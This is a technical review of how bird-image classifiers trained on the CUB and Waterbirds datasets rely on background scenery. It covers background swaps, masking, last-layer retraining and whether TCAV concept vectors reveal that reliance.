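# Background cues in bird-image classifiers and whether concept and prototype explanations reveal them

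## Bird photographs, their backgrounds, and what it means to detect reliance on them

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a label to a picture. Its builders run thousands of labelled photographs through the network and adjust its internal weights until the outputs match the labels. Anything in the photographs that helps predict the label can therefore influence the classifier, including the scenery behind a bird. Gulls mostly appear near water and woodpeckers on trunks, so a network can score well partly by responding to the waves or the bark. A feature of the surroundings that helps in this way is called a background cue.

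Explanation methods are supposed to reveal such cues by showing what a prediction is based on in terms a person can understand. Concept explanations use properties that people can name or recognise, such as "red wing" or "water". Prototype explanations match parts of a picture with stored parts of training pictures. Researchers have tested both kinds largely on a single collection of bird photographs and on datasets made from it.

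### The CUB photographs

*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes a collection, usually called CUB, of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, most of them North American. Wah and colleagues took the species names from an online field guide, searched Flickr for pictures, and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to filter the results. Most species have about 60 photographs. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue gives the official split as 5,994 training images and 5,794 test images, or roughly thirty training images per species. That is not much material for learning to distinguish two sparrows that, according to Wah and colleagues, even expert birdwatchers can barely tell apart.

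CUB became a standard dataset for testing explanations because of its annotations. Workers described each bird using 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options. They also drew a box around the bird and marked 15 body parts, each located at the median of five workers' clicks. The attribute answers are rougher than the part locations. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) note in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that each image's answers come from one worker, who also rated their certainty from 1 (not observable) to 4 (definitely). They show a photograph of little more than a bird's head for which the worker still filled in body and tail attributes.

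CUB's attribute annotations make it attractive for explaining classifiers, but all 28 attribute groups describe the bird, and none covers background features such as water, branches or sky.

An outline mask is a second image, the same size as the photograph, that marks every pixel as bird or not bird. Hugging Face's *Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB-200-2011) Dataset*, a public copy of the collection, pairs all 11,788 photographs with masks. An experimenter can use them to cut out a bird and place it on a different background.

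Caltech, which hosts the dataset, warns that some CUB images also appear in ImageNet, the large general photo collection on which many networks are first trained. A network that starts from ImageNet training may therefore have already been trained on some of the supposedly unseen test images, including their backgrounds.

Scenery can help predict a bird's species because species differ in habitat, as birdwatchers know. All About Birds' *Four Keys to Bird Identification* (2009), a beginner's guide from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, lists habitat as one of its four keys, alongside size and shape, colour pattern, and behaviour. It gives the example of two medium-sized, yellow-bellied flycatchers. The Great Crested Flycatcher keeps to woods and their edges and hunts among the upper branches, while the Western Kingbird hunts from fences and wires in open country. Some species are less tied to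 a habitat than others. *StatEcoNet* (2021), a study of models that predict where species occur, analysed surveys in Oregon. It places the Western Meadowlark in grassland and the Common Yellowthroat in very wet vegetation, but calls the Song Sparrow more of a generalist. All three are CUB species, and the surroundings narrow the options much less for the sparrow than for the other two.

Wah and colleagues mention backgrounds only as a difficulty, because they make photographs of the same species look different from each other. Backgrounds can also differ on average between species, even if they vary a lot within each one, and a network can exploit that average difference.

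### Spurious correlation and background reliance

A spurious correlation is a link between an image feature and the label that holds in the training data but is not part of what defines the label. A meadowlark on a beach is still a meadowlark, so the link between meadowlarks and grass is spurious, even though it reflects the species' real habitat and helps identify the bird in the field. CUB's training and test photographs come from the same Flickr searches, so the link between species and habitat appears in both. High accuracy on the ordinary test set therefore does not indicate whether a network uses that link.

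Background reliance is how much a classifier's prediction changes when only the pixels outside the bird change. To measure it, an experimenter keeps everything inside the bird's outline mask, replaces the rest, and compares the classifier's outputs for the two pictures. If the prediction for a picture of a gull over the sea changes from gull to warbler when a forest replaces the sea, the classifier relies heavily on the background for that image.

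The strength of the correlation between birds and backgrounds in the training data doesn't determine how much a classifier relies on the background. Either can be strong while the other is weak, and two networks trained on the same photographs can rely on the background to very different degrees. Evidence that gulls and water tend to appear together in the training set is therefore a reason to suspect that a classifier relies on water, but it doesn't show that it does.

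### Waterbirds

In CUB, the link between bird and scene is uneven and nobody has documented it. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset in which the strength of that link is known. They labelled seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls, puffins and terns) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) as waterbirds, and all other CUB species as landbirds. They used the outline masks to cut out each bird and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a collection of photographs of locations. Water scenes show an ocean or a natural lake, and land scenes show a bamboo forest or a broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching kind of scene and 5% on the other. In the test set, each class is split evenly between land and water scenes.

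The resulting dataset, Waterbirds, has four groups. Sagawa and colleagues report 4,795 training images in total, with 56 in the smallest group. *Mind the GAP* (2024) and *SAGE* (2026), which both train on it, list identical counts for the four groups, and these match both figures.

| Group | Training images | Test images | "Go by the background" is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | right |
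| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | wrong |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | wrong |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | right |
| Total | 4,795 | 5,794 | |

Suppose a classifier uses only the background and labels every water scene "waterbird" and every land scene "landbird". It would be right for 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95.0%), but only 2,255 + 642 = 2,897 of the 5,794 test images (exactly 50%). Labeling every test image "landbird" would be more accurate, at 77.8%, because landbirds outnumber waterbirds.

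Overall accuracy can hide reliance on the background. When Sagawa and colleagues report average test accuracy, they weight the four combinations of bird type and background by their share of the skewed training set. The background-only rule therefore scores 95% on the test set as well, even though it uses no information about the bird. For this reason, researchers often report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination the classifier handles worst. The background-only rule scores zero on this measure. Real networks fall between this rule and a perfect classifier. The standard network that Sagawa and colleagues trained reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

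There are harsher variants. *AIM* (2025) also uses Waterbirds-100%, in which every training bird has the matching scene, so the background-only rule makes no training errors. Another dataset, TravelingBirds, keeps the 200 species and changes their backgrounds between training and test.

Waterbirds has defects that make its worst-group accuracy less reliable as a direct measure of background reliance. *MaskTune* (2022) documents that some of the Places scenes already contained birds, so an image labeled "landbird" can also show a waterbird. It also documents that some land species are labeled "waterbird", apparently because similar names were confused. A species list in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026), which tags CUB species as "water" or "land", puts the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee under "water".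 If those tags follow the Waterbirds labels, a text search for "tern" probably caused these errors, because all three names contain those letters.

At about 60 photographs per species, three such species would make up around 7% of all the birds labelled as waterbirds. If one of these meadowlarks appears in front of a forest, a classifier that correctly answers "landbird" is marked wrong, just as one misled by the forest would be. After both repairs, a standard network in the *MaskTune* experiments reached 80.8% on its worst group. The earlier 60% is a published figure, while the 80.8% comes from a new training run, so the repairs may not explain the whole difference, but it is large enough to justify caution about small gaps on the original version.

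Waterbirds is also a narrow test for concept methods. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for editing the internal representations of vision models, moved its Waterbirds results to an appendix and flagged the dataset as low-quality because each of its two background concepts is the absence of the other. Every scene is either land or water, so a method that has found one has also found the other.

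### Concept explanations and prototype explanations

Before a network outputs a label, it turns the picture into a long list of numbers, its internal activations. Many concept explanations work by looking for a named property in those numbers. In the procedure that Zaigrajew and colleagues describe, the analyst runs two sets of images through the network, one with the concept and one without (500 of each, where the data allow), and computes a direction that separates their activations, called the concept vector. In the simplest version, it runs from the average of the images without the concept to the average of the images with it. The analyst can check how far a new picture lies along this direction, or subtract that component from the activations and see whether the prediction changes. A concept bottleneck model instead builds the concepts into the classifier. It first predicts a list of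 concept scores and then predicts the label from those scores alone. When the list consists of CUB attributes, water has no score of its own, so scenery can affect the label only through a score with some other name, such as "orange beak". Saralajew and colleagues point out that this is quite possible, since each internal feature in the usual networks can draw on most or all of the image.

A prototype network explains its classifications by comparing new photographs with examples from training. During training, it stores prototypes, each the internal feature of a patch from a training photograph, and learns which species each one supports. Given a new photograph, it computes how closely regions of the picture resemble each prototype and adds up the resemblances into a score for each species. The explanation shows regions of the new photograph next to the training patches they resemble. Nobody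 has to name concepts in advance. The basic design doesn't restrict the patches to the bird, so a prototype may show a red crown or a stretch of open water. Finding open water among the prototypes for a gull is at least a reason to run a background swap.

### What counts as detection

To detect a classifier's reliance on the background, an explanation method has to show that reliance whenever it exists, without reporting it falsely. It also has to work when nobody has named the cue beforehand, and to distinguish what the network encodes from what its prediction depends on.

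Testing an explanation method for misses and false alarms requires classifiers whose reliance on a cue is already known. Background swaps provide some. Experimenters can also plant a cue, adding an artificial feature to training images so that they know what the model relies on. In the *MaskTune* experiments, for example, a small blue square appears in the corner of 99% of the handwritten digits in one class and 1% of those in the other. A method that fails to reveal the square in a network that depends on it has produced a miss. False alarms get less attention but matter as much, because a method that pointed to water in every bird classifier would never miss a case of reliance on water but would be useless. The natural control is a network trained on images with no link between bird and scene.

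To compute a concept vector for water, an analyst must already suspect that water is a cue and collect pictures of it. This requirement is easy to overlook on Waterbirds, where the group labels identify the cue. In ordinary CUB photographs, the useful cue might be reeds, a feeder or the wire on which a kingbird sits, and a negative result for water would not show whether the classifier relies on any of these.

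A classifier can encode the background without relying on it. Two classifiers could share every layer except the last, with activations in the shared layers that distinguish lakes from forests well. If the last layer gives this distinction a large weight in one classifier and no weight in the other, only the first relies on the background, although both encode it. Bird classifiers probably encode the background whether or not they rely on it, since they commonly start from networks already trained on general photographs, as those of Sagawa and colleagues did, and such a network can be expected to distinguish a lake from a forest before it is trained on any CUB images. Finding that "water" is readable from the activations is therefore weak evidence that a classifier relies on it. Similarly, in tests by Zaigrajew and colleagues, how accurately a vector detected a concept was a poor guide to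 how removing it changed the predictions.

Even if a method met all four requirements, experiments with people would be needed to find out whether they notice the cue when reading the explanation. A viewer who sees a patch of sea next to a gull may well take it as a sign that the classifier identifies birds well, since birdwatchers also use habitat to identify birds.

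## How much accuracy depends on the background

An experimenter can find out whether a classifier relies on the background without an explanation method, by changing the picture and seeing how the predictions change. The usual tests are swapping the background, masking it, showing it without the bird, and comparing accuracy between groups of pictures. These tests can give very different numbers for the same network because each measures something slightly different.

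### What each test measures

A background swap follows the definition of background reliance most closely. The experimenter counts the correct answers that the classifier loses when the scene changes. This count misses some changes, such as a switch from one wrong species to another. Pasting can also leave the bird with a hard edge or a rim of its old sky, the light may not match the new scene, and the bird may be in an implausible place, such as a duck in midair among bamboo. Any of these flaws could lower accuracy, and the loss would look like reliance on the background.

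Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, avoid part of this problem by comparing pasted pictures only with other pasted pictures. Using ImageNet rather than CUB, they removed the object from 1,137 photographs, filled the hole, and pasted in other objects, some closely related to the original and some unrelated. Because every picture was made this way, pasting alone can't explain why models do worse on the mismatched ones. Accuracy fell by roughly 9 to 19 percentage points between the best-matched and the worst-matched pairings. The decline appeared in all 35 models and remained after controlling for the object's size and position and for visible seams around it.

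Masking covers the background with a flat colour. It tests how well a classifier performs without the scenery, whereas a swap tests how well it performs with scenery that may be misleading. The models that Bersch and colleagues examined lost 12 to 16 points of accuracy when objects appeared on plain black, plain white or noise. Some of that loss may occur because the pictures are unusual, since few training photographs show objects on such backgrounds. An experimenter can check this by training a second network on masked pictures. The mask also has to be accurate, because one that is too tight cuts off legs and bills and one that is too loose leaves some scenery in.

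Testing a network on the background alone shows whether it can use the scenery to predict the label. With the object removed, six representative models in the same experiments still classified 13.3% of images correctly, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The best of the 35 models had the right class among its top five answers about 40% of the time. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the right one. But a network that uses the scenery when the bird is missing might ignore it when a bird is in view, so this test alone can't establish that the network relies on the background. Researchers also need to fill the hole left by the bird, because its shape reveals the bird's outline.

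Comparing groups requires only labels for the scenery, so it also works on unedited photographs. But the groups can differ in ways other than scenery. In Waterbirds, only 23% of the training images show waterbirds, so a classifier may do badly on waterbirds in forests partly because it predicts "waterbird" too rarely. Comparing them with waterbirds on water, rather than with landbirds, controls for this.

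### Two hundred species in front of new scenery

Most work on Waterbirds uses two classes and a correlation that the experimenters introduced. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023), in *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, studied what networks learn from CUB's original photographs. They trained classifiers on the ordinary training set to identify all 200 species, then tested them on the same task with both the ordinary test photographs and the pasted Waterbirds pictures.

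Aniraj and colleagues used two kinds of network, each in three sizes. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, which builds features from small neighbouring areas of the picture. Its starting weights came from training on ImageNet. The vision transformer, or ViT, cuts the picture into patches and exchanges information among all of them. Its starting weights came from DINOv2, a method that learns from photographs without labels. In the main comparison, they froze these pretrained layers and trained only the final classification layer. They also trained a second set of classifiers on pictures after blacking out the background with masks that a separate network predicted.

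| Network (frozen) | Ordinary training: CUB photographs | Ordinary training: new scenes | Masked training and test: CUB photographs | Masked training and test: new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-S | 86.6% | 55.8% | 84.4% | 77.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88.0% | 66.0% | 85.7% | 80.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 88.1% | 66.8% | 87.4% | 82.8% |
| ViT-S | 88.3% | 71.2% | 87.9% | 84.1% |
| ViT-B | 89.2% | 76.7% | 90.1% | 86.9% |
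| ViT-L | 89.8% | 80.8% | 91.1% | 88.3% |

The six networks' accuracies are within about three points of each other on the ordinary photographs but 25 points apart on the new scenes. ConvNeXt-B loses 22 points, ViT-B 12.5 and ViT-L 9. The transformers' smaller losses may not be due to their architecture, because the two families also differ in pretraining and in image size (518 pixels a side for the transformers, 224 for ConvNeXt).

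The masked columns allow a rough estimate of how much of the loss is due to pasting. With perfect masks, a CUB test photograph and its pasted version would look nearly identical, each showing the bird on black. Yet ConvNeXt-B is still 5.6 points less accurate on the pasted version, ViT-B 3.2 and ViT-L 2.8. Little scenery remains in these pictures, so the likely cause is damage from cutting, pasting and masking. The predicted masks were also less accurate on the pasted pictures, with a standard overlap score for the bird area falling from 96.1 to 91.8. If ordinary classifiers lose about as much accuracy from such damage, reliance on the background accounts for about 16 of the 22 points ConvNeXt-B lost, 9 of ViT-B's 12.5 and 6 of ViT-L's 9.

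Half the birds in the Waterbirds test set are pasted onto backgrounds that match their habitat, such as gulls over water, so these figures don't show the worst case.

The networks lose little or no accuracy when they are trained and tested without the background. On CUB, ViT-B scores 90.1% without the background and 89.2% with it, while ConvNeXt-B scores 2.3 points lower without it. When Aniraj and colleagues trained all the layers instead of only the last, both networks were more accurate with the background masked than with it visible. The loss is many times larger if the background changes after training, because the classifier has learned to use a cue that it could have done without.

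Masking the background at test time would have missed most of the transformers' dependence on it. A misleading background harms the ordinary ViT-B far more than a missing one. Its accuracy drops by only 1.5 points when the backgrounds of CUB photographs are blacked out, but by 12.5 points when they are replaced with different scenes. Blacking out those new scenes raises its accuracy from 76.7% to 83.0%.

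Ordinary test accuracy also doesn't show when a model will do worse on new scenes. Training all the layers of ViT-B raised its CUB accuracy from 89.2% to 89.4% but lowered its accuracy on new scenes from 76.7% to 68.4%. The same change raised ConvNeXt-B's accuracy on new scenes by ten points. The longer training runs also used extra image mixing and other changes to the recipe, so it is hard to tell what caused either shift.

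### Why masking inside the network comes too late

If the background is the problem, it seems natural to remove it, and there are two places to do so. Write *x* for the picture, *m* for a mask that is 1 on the bird and 0 elsewhere, *h* for the layers that compute features, and *g* for the final classifier. Early masking blanks out the pixels before the network processes them:

*y* = *g*(*h*(*x* ⊙ *m*))

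Late masking runs the whole picture through the network and then blanks out the features at background locations, using a coarser copy of the mask, *m′*:

*y* = *g*(*h*(*x*) ⊙ *m′*)

Here ⊙ means multiplying position by position. The fully trained ViT-B of Aniraj and colleagues reached 88.8% on new scenes with early masking and 74.8% with late masking, although both versions appear to leave only the bird. For ConvNeXt-B, the figures were 87.0% and 78.4%.

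The difference arises because a late feature contains information from beyond its own position. By the last layer, the feature at the position of a gull's wing depends on a large part of the picture, and in a transformer it can depend on the whole picture from the first layer onwards. Deleting the features at the sea's positions therefore leaves some information about the sea at the wing's position.

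If this explanation is right, moving the mask to an earlier layer should improve accuracy, and in ConvNeXt it did. The small version scored 77.2% on new scenes with the mask after the last stage, 81.2% with the mask one stage earlier, and 88.0% with the mask on the picture itself. In the large version, moving the mask one stage earlier barely helped (79.4%, 79.7% and 88.2%), so the mixing had presumably already happened by the second-last stage. Accuracy also depends on which features the classifier uses. The late-masked ViT-B that scored 74.8% used the patch features together with a summary feature for the whole picture. A version that used only the average of the patch features scored 84.5%, still well below early masking.

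A follow-up, *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025), supports the same account with masks generated by the network itself. The first stage of its classifier processes the whole picture and selects the patches that belong to the bird, and the second stage receives only those patches. The paper suggests that earlier designs may let background information through because they apply the mask late and because the mask is soft, meaning that background positions keep a small weight instead of zero. Its ablations suggest that late masking accounts for nearly all of the lost accuracy. The full system scored 86.1% on the 200 species in new scenes. Using soft masks lowered the score to 85.7%, while removing the second stage, which turns it back into a late-masking system, lowered it to 76.0%.

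### Waterbirds and the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson trained a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, on the two-class Waterbirds task. It reached 98.1% accuracy on average and 74.9% on the worst group. Worst-group accuracy varies a good deal with the training settings, and this figure is fifteen points above the one Sagawa and colleagues got with ordinary training.

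To find out what such a network has learned about birds, they then trained networks on versions of the training set with 50%, 95% and 100% of the birds on matching scenes, and on a version with every bird on plain grey. They tested each network on birds in scenes and on birds on grey.

| Training pictures | Worst group, birds in scenes | Worst group, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on matching scenes | 91.9% | 94.7% |
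| 95% on matching scenes | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% on matching scenes | 38.4% | 94% |
| All on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row, which was trained without any mismatched examples, misclassifies most birds in its worst group. But it classifies birds on a grey background almost as well as a network trained only on such images. It had learned to tell the birds apart, but in the worst group the background overrode what it had learned.

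The network in the last row had no chance to learn any link between birds and scenery, yet its worst-group accuracy is 75.2%, about the same as under ordinary training. Its predictions change with the background, so it relies on the background in the sense used here, but a spurious correlation in its Waterbirds training can't be the reason. Unfamiliar clutter around the bird may be enough to cause this. A low worst-group score therefore doesn't prove that a classifier has learned the correlation in its training set. Comparing the first two rows gives better evidence, because both networks trained on birds in scenes and only the correlation differed.

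Kirichenko and colleagues propose a remedy that takes little computation. They train the network in the ordinary way, then replace only its last layer with a logistic regression on the activations, fitted to a small set of held-out pictures in which all four combinations of bird and scene are equally common. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Group DRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, retrains the whole network with extra weight on whichever group is doing worst. It reached 91.4% worst-group accuracy and 93.5% average accuracy.

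Only the last layer changed, so the activations must already have contained the information that separates waterbirds from landbirds. The old last layer gave that information too little weight relative to the background.

A further observation in the same work makes this concrete. The network's score for a composite picture is close to the score for the bird alone plus the score for the scene alone. Suppose a duck contributes +2 towards "waterbird" and a forest contributes −3. The sum is −1 and the network answers "landbird", though the same duck on grey would get the right answer. If the new last layer shrinks the forest's contribution to −0.5, the duck wins. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

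Why would ordinary training overweight the scenery when both cues are there? Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, find one reason in the mathematics of the last layer. Training usually penalises large weights. Rescale the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, and the quantity that training minimises becomes

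average error + *τ* · Σ *v*ⱼ² / *λ*ⱼ

where *v*ⱼ is the weight on direction *j* after rescaling, *λ*ⱼ is how much the original activations varied in that direction, and *τ* sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing by *λ*ⱼ makes it cheap to use a direction in which the activations vary a lot and expensive to use one in which they vary little. If the scenery, which fills much of the picture, produces the larger variation, the last layer will lean towards it even when the bird is the better guide.

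Whitening removes this preference by doing the rescaling first and then applying the penalty evenly. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points without background labels or extra images. This is good evidence that the preference matters on Waterbirds, but it won't matter in every dataset. On a text benchmark with a different spurious cue, whitening made no significant difference.

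Retraining the last layer works poorly without mismatched pictures. When Roder and Schweighofer (2026) withheld all of them in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, worst-group accuracy was 15.1%, below the 33.4% of ordinary training under the same conditions. Without these pictures, a network can still learn to tell birds apart, but the new last layer can't learn to discount the background. Retraining only the last layer also leaves background information in the activations. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), who also tried the method on medical images in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, conclude that retrained classifiers remain susceptible to spurious correlations.

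Label errors make all of these figures somewhat imprecise. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020), a study of classification among similar categories, estimates that about 4% of the species labels in CUB are wrong. These errors lower the scores on original and pasted photographs alike, so they mostly cancel out when the two are compared. They also usually leave the label in the two-class task unchanged, since a mislabelled sparrow is usually still a landbird. A more serious problem is that some land species are apparently labelled "waterbird". A classifier that judged every bird correctly would therefore score only about 93% on waterbirds in forests, and one that scored higher would have learned the labelling mistakes as well. The copies of the dataset in use also differ slightly. Holstege and colleagues list 12 fewer landbirds on land and 12 more waterbirds on water than the usual counts.

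### Current pretrained networks

Recent networks are pretrained on far larger and more varied data than the ResNet-50 in these experiments, and there are signs that they no longer pick up the background cue in Waterbirds. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) had planned to use the dataset to measure how well their method removes a spurious correlation. They dropped the measure because DINOv2, a standard vision transformer and SigLIP (a network trained to match pictures with captions) "do not seem to catch the spurious correlation in the first place". This is a passing remark in an appendix, without accuracy figures. Their score divides by the difference between a classifier trained on the skewed data and one trained on balanced data, so presumably they found this difference too small to divide by.

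The figures in the follow-up by Aniraj and colleagues show a similar pattern for DINOv2. When they train all its layers on Waterbirds, they report a worst-group accuracy of about 96%, higher than that of earlier methods designed to improve it. The same kind of network gets 68.4% when trained on CUB's 200 species and tested on new scenes.

These two results are compatible because the tasks differ in difficulty. A modern network can easily tell a duck from a sparrow, so the background adds little to the evidence from the bird itself. Background cues help more when the network has to distinguish sparrow species with only about thirty training photographs of each. Low reliance on the background in Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that a species classifier built from the same network will also rely on it little. On a test with nine broad ImageNet classes, DINOv2 even showed a larger accuracy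 gap between suitable and random backgrounds (6.0 points for the base-sized model) than standard networks trained only on ImageNet.

Networks that match pictures with captions can classify images without training on the task by choosing the label that best fits the picture, but they do badly on Waterbirds when used this way. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) reports worst-group accuracies of 51.3% for CLIP and 50.9% for SigLIP 2, with averages of 74.5% and 72.4%. Roder and Schweighofer found only 31.5% for CLIP and 38.0% for SAM 3, a model that outlines objects named in a prompt. Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, reached 70.6% when instructed to ignore the background, and much less without that instruction.

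None of this contradicts the remark about SigLIP, because Dhimoila and colleagues trained a new classification layer on the network's features, while the caption-matching tests involved no such training. The twenty-point disagreement over CLIP suggests that model version and wording matter a great deal. The label is also ambiguous. "Waterbird" in a caption may fit any bird on water, so matching it to a sparrow over a lake is arguably reasonable.

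These networks' features include the background. Zaazou and Thomas compared the features of 300,000 composite pictures with the sum of the features for the object alone and the background alone. On a scale where 1 means that the two point in the same direction, SigLIP 2 scored about 0.9, CLIP about 0.8 and DINOv2 about 0.65. In SigLIP 2 and CLIP, then, the background is a nearly separate component that any classifier can use.

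A classifier can represent the object in its features without using that information in its answer. In ImageNet experiments by Bersch and colleagues, a vision transformer sometimes gave the wrong answer even though many of its individual patches indicated the right object. Using those patches to re-rank its answers raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points.

The most direct way to reduce reliance on the background is to swap backgrounds during training as well as testing. Roder and Schweighofer hand-labelled the rough position of the bird in 287 training pictures and trained a small network to find it in the rest. They then cut out the birds, filled the holes, and recombined birds and scenes at random while training the classifier. With no mismatched pictures in the original training set, their method reached 92.2% accuracy on the worst group, against 79.1% for the next-best method, which had exact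 outlines of every bird. Zaazou and Thomas also exceeded 90% under those conditions, by training CLIP and SigLIP 2 to produce the same features for a bird whatever scene it appeared in. Their result is less surprising because the extra training used CUB birds and Places scenes, the two collections used to build Waterbirds.

The quality of the filling mattered little for the automated swaps. Filling the hole with the picture's average colour lowered accuracy by only about two points. Masks that missed the edges of the bird did much more harm, because they left bits of wing and tail in the supposedly empty scenes, and these were then carried into the new picture along with the old background.

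## Testing a classifier for a named background concept

Swapping backgrounds can show that a classifier relies on scenery, but because it replaces the whole scene at once, it doesn't show whether the water, the sky, or the reeds mattered. With a concept vector, an analyst can test one named property on unedited photographs. The analyst has to think of the property first, a limitation that methods for discovering concepts automatically are meant to remove.

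### From photographs of water to a score

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced concept vectors and a test called TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors"). An analyst could use TCAV to test whether a classifier uses water when it labels a bird "waterbird".

The analyst first collects a set of photographs that show water and a second set of random photographs. The sets can be small. Kim and colleagues used 30 search-engine pictures per concept to find that arms matter for a network's "dumbbell" class, although an arm is not part of a dumbbell.

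The vector *f*(*x*) holds the activations that picture *x* produces at one chosen layer. Kim and colleagues fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets' activations with a flat boundary, rather than taking the difference between the sets' averages. The concept vector *v* is perpendicular to this boundary, has length 1 and points towards the water side.

Up to this point the analyst has learned only whether the layer encodes water. The next step concerns the prediction. Let *h*(*f*(*x*)) be the "waterbird" score that the rest of the network computes from those activations. The analyst works out how fast the score rises when the activations move a tiny distance *ε* along *v*:

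*S*(*x*) = lim (*ε* → 0) [*h*(*f*(*x*) + *εv*) − *h*(*f*(*x*))] / *ε* = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

Here ∇*h*, the gradient, lists how strongly the score responds to each activation. A positive *S*(*x*) means that a nudge towards "water" would raise the "waterbird" score for this picture. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which that holds:

TCAV = (number of waterbird pictures with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (number of waterbird pictures)

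For a small invented example, take a layer with only two activations and suppose that the separator gives *v* = (0.8, 0.6).

| Picture | Gradient of the "waterbird" score | *S*(*x*) |
|---|---|---|
| Gull over the sea | (2, 1) | 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2 |
| Duck on a lake | (1, −0.5) | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 |
| Grebe among reeds | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 |
| Tern above a beach | (0.1, 0) | 0.08 |
| Puffin on a rock | (−1, 0.5) | −0.8 + 0.3 = −0.5 |

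Four of the five values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. The tern counts as much as the gull, although its value is more than 25 times smaller. A high score therefore means that the water direction favours the class consistently, though perhaps only very slightly. Kim and colleagues note that a different measure could take the sizes of the values into account.

The TCAV score also depends on the choice of layer. The class score is usually a weighted sum of the activations in the layer just before the output, so the gradient at that layer is the same for every picture and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. Earlier layers can give values in between.

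### Comparing with chance

Any two sets of photographs will produce a vector, even sets drawn at random. The TCAV score averages 0.5 across many vectors from random sets, because swapping the two sets reverses the vector and turns a score of *s* into 1 − *s*. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the concept vector many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random photographs each time. They accept the concept only if the mean score differs significantly from 0.5 in a t-test. The test catches some false alarms, such as a high score for "dotted" with the zebra class in one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier.

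This test is easy to pass, though. With 500 runs, scores that average 0.53 and typically vary by 0.2 would pass. The water photographs also stay the same in every run while the random ones change. A flaw in the water photographs would therefore affect all 500 vectors, and the scores would still look stable.

The most direct evidence that TCAV scores track what a network uses comes from an experiment with a planted cue. Kim and colleagues wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks, varying how likely the caption was to name the object. They tested the networks on pictures without captions, where a network that depended on the caption should do badly. For cabs, every network's accuracy stayed high, and so did the TCAV score for the image. For cucumbers, both the accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the image rose as the captions became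 less reliable.

This is encouraging, but only four networks were tested, and the experimenters knew exactly which two concepts to compare. Captions are also easy to isolate. Kim and colleagues shuffled all the other pixels in the caption examples, so nothing else in the picture could contribute to the vector. Water is harder to isolate in a bird dataset because the photographs of water also have birds in them.

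### A "water" vector that responds to waterbirds

An analyst might take both sets of pictures from the Waterbirds training data, where 1,057 of the 1,241 water scenes (85%) show a waterbird and 3,498 of the 3,554 land scenes (98%) show a landbird. A separator that used only the bird would correctly sort about 92% of a sample with equal numbers of each scene. Its normal vector would be labeled "water" but would represent waterbirds, so TCAV would give "water" a high score even in a classifier that uses only the bird.

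Zaigrajew and colleagues ran into this problem while preparing SWORDBENCH. In preliminary experiments, for which they give no figures, naive random sampling on Waterbirds produced vectors aligned with features of the bird instead of its surroundings. Their remedy is to hold the type of bird constant, which they call stratified sampling:

| Concept | Pictures with the concept | Pictures without it |
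|---|---|---|
| Land | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water |
| Water | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land |

The type of bird no longer helps to separate the two sets, so the separator must rely on other differences. The resulting vectors detect the scenery well. Zaigrajew and colleagues measure this by the probability that a random picture with the concept lies further along the vector than a random picture without it. For vectors from a linear separator, this probability was between 0.94 and 0.99 in CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP.

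However, a vector that detects its concept well may not represent only that concept. Since every Waterbirds scene is either land or water, the land and water vectors should be exact opposites, with a cosine similarity of −1. The similarity was −0.80 in SigLIP and −0.70 in CLIP, but only −0.33 in DINOv2. Scarce data may be one reason. Both groups of mismatched training pictures contain far fewer than the benchmark's usual 500. Many different directions can separate so few points in a 768-dimensional activation space, and some of them will also reflect other differences between the two sets.

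Ordinary CUB photographs have no scene labels, so an analyst who wants to stratify them must first label the scenes and find enough gulls away from water. The analyst can instead use the outline masks to paste each bird onto both a water scene and a land scene, so that the two sets contain identical birds. Photographs of empty lakes would also avoid the confound, but a bird classifier's response to a picture without a bird may have little to do with its normal behaviour.

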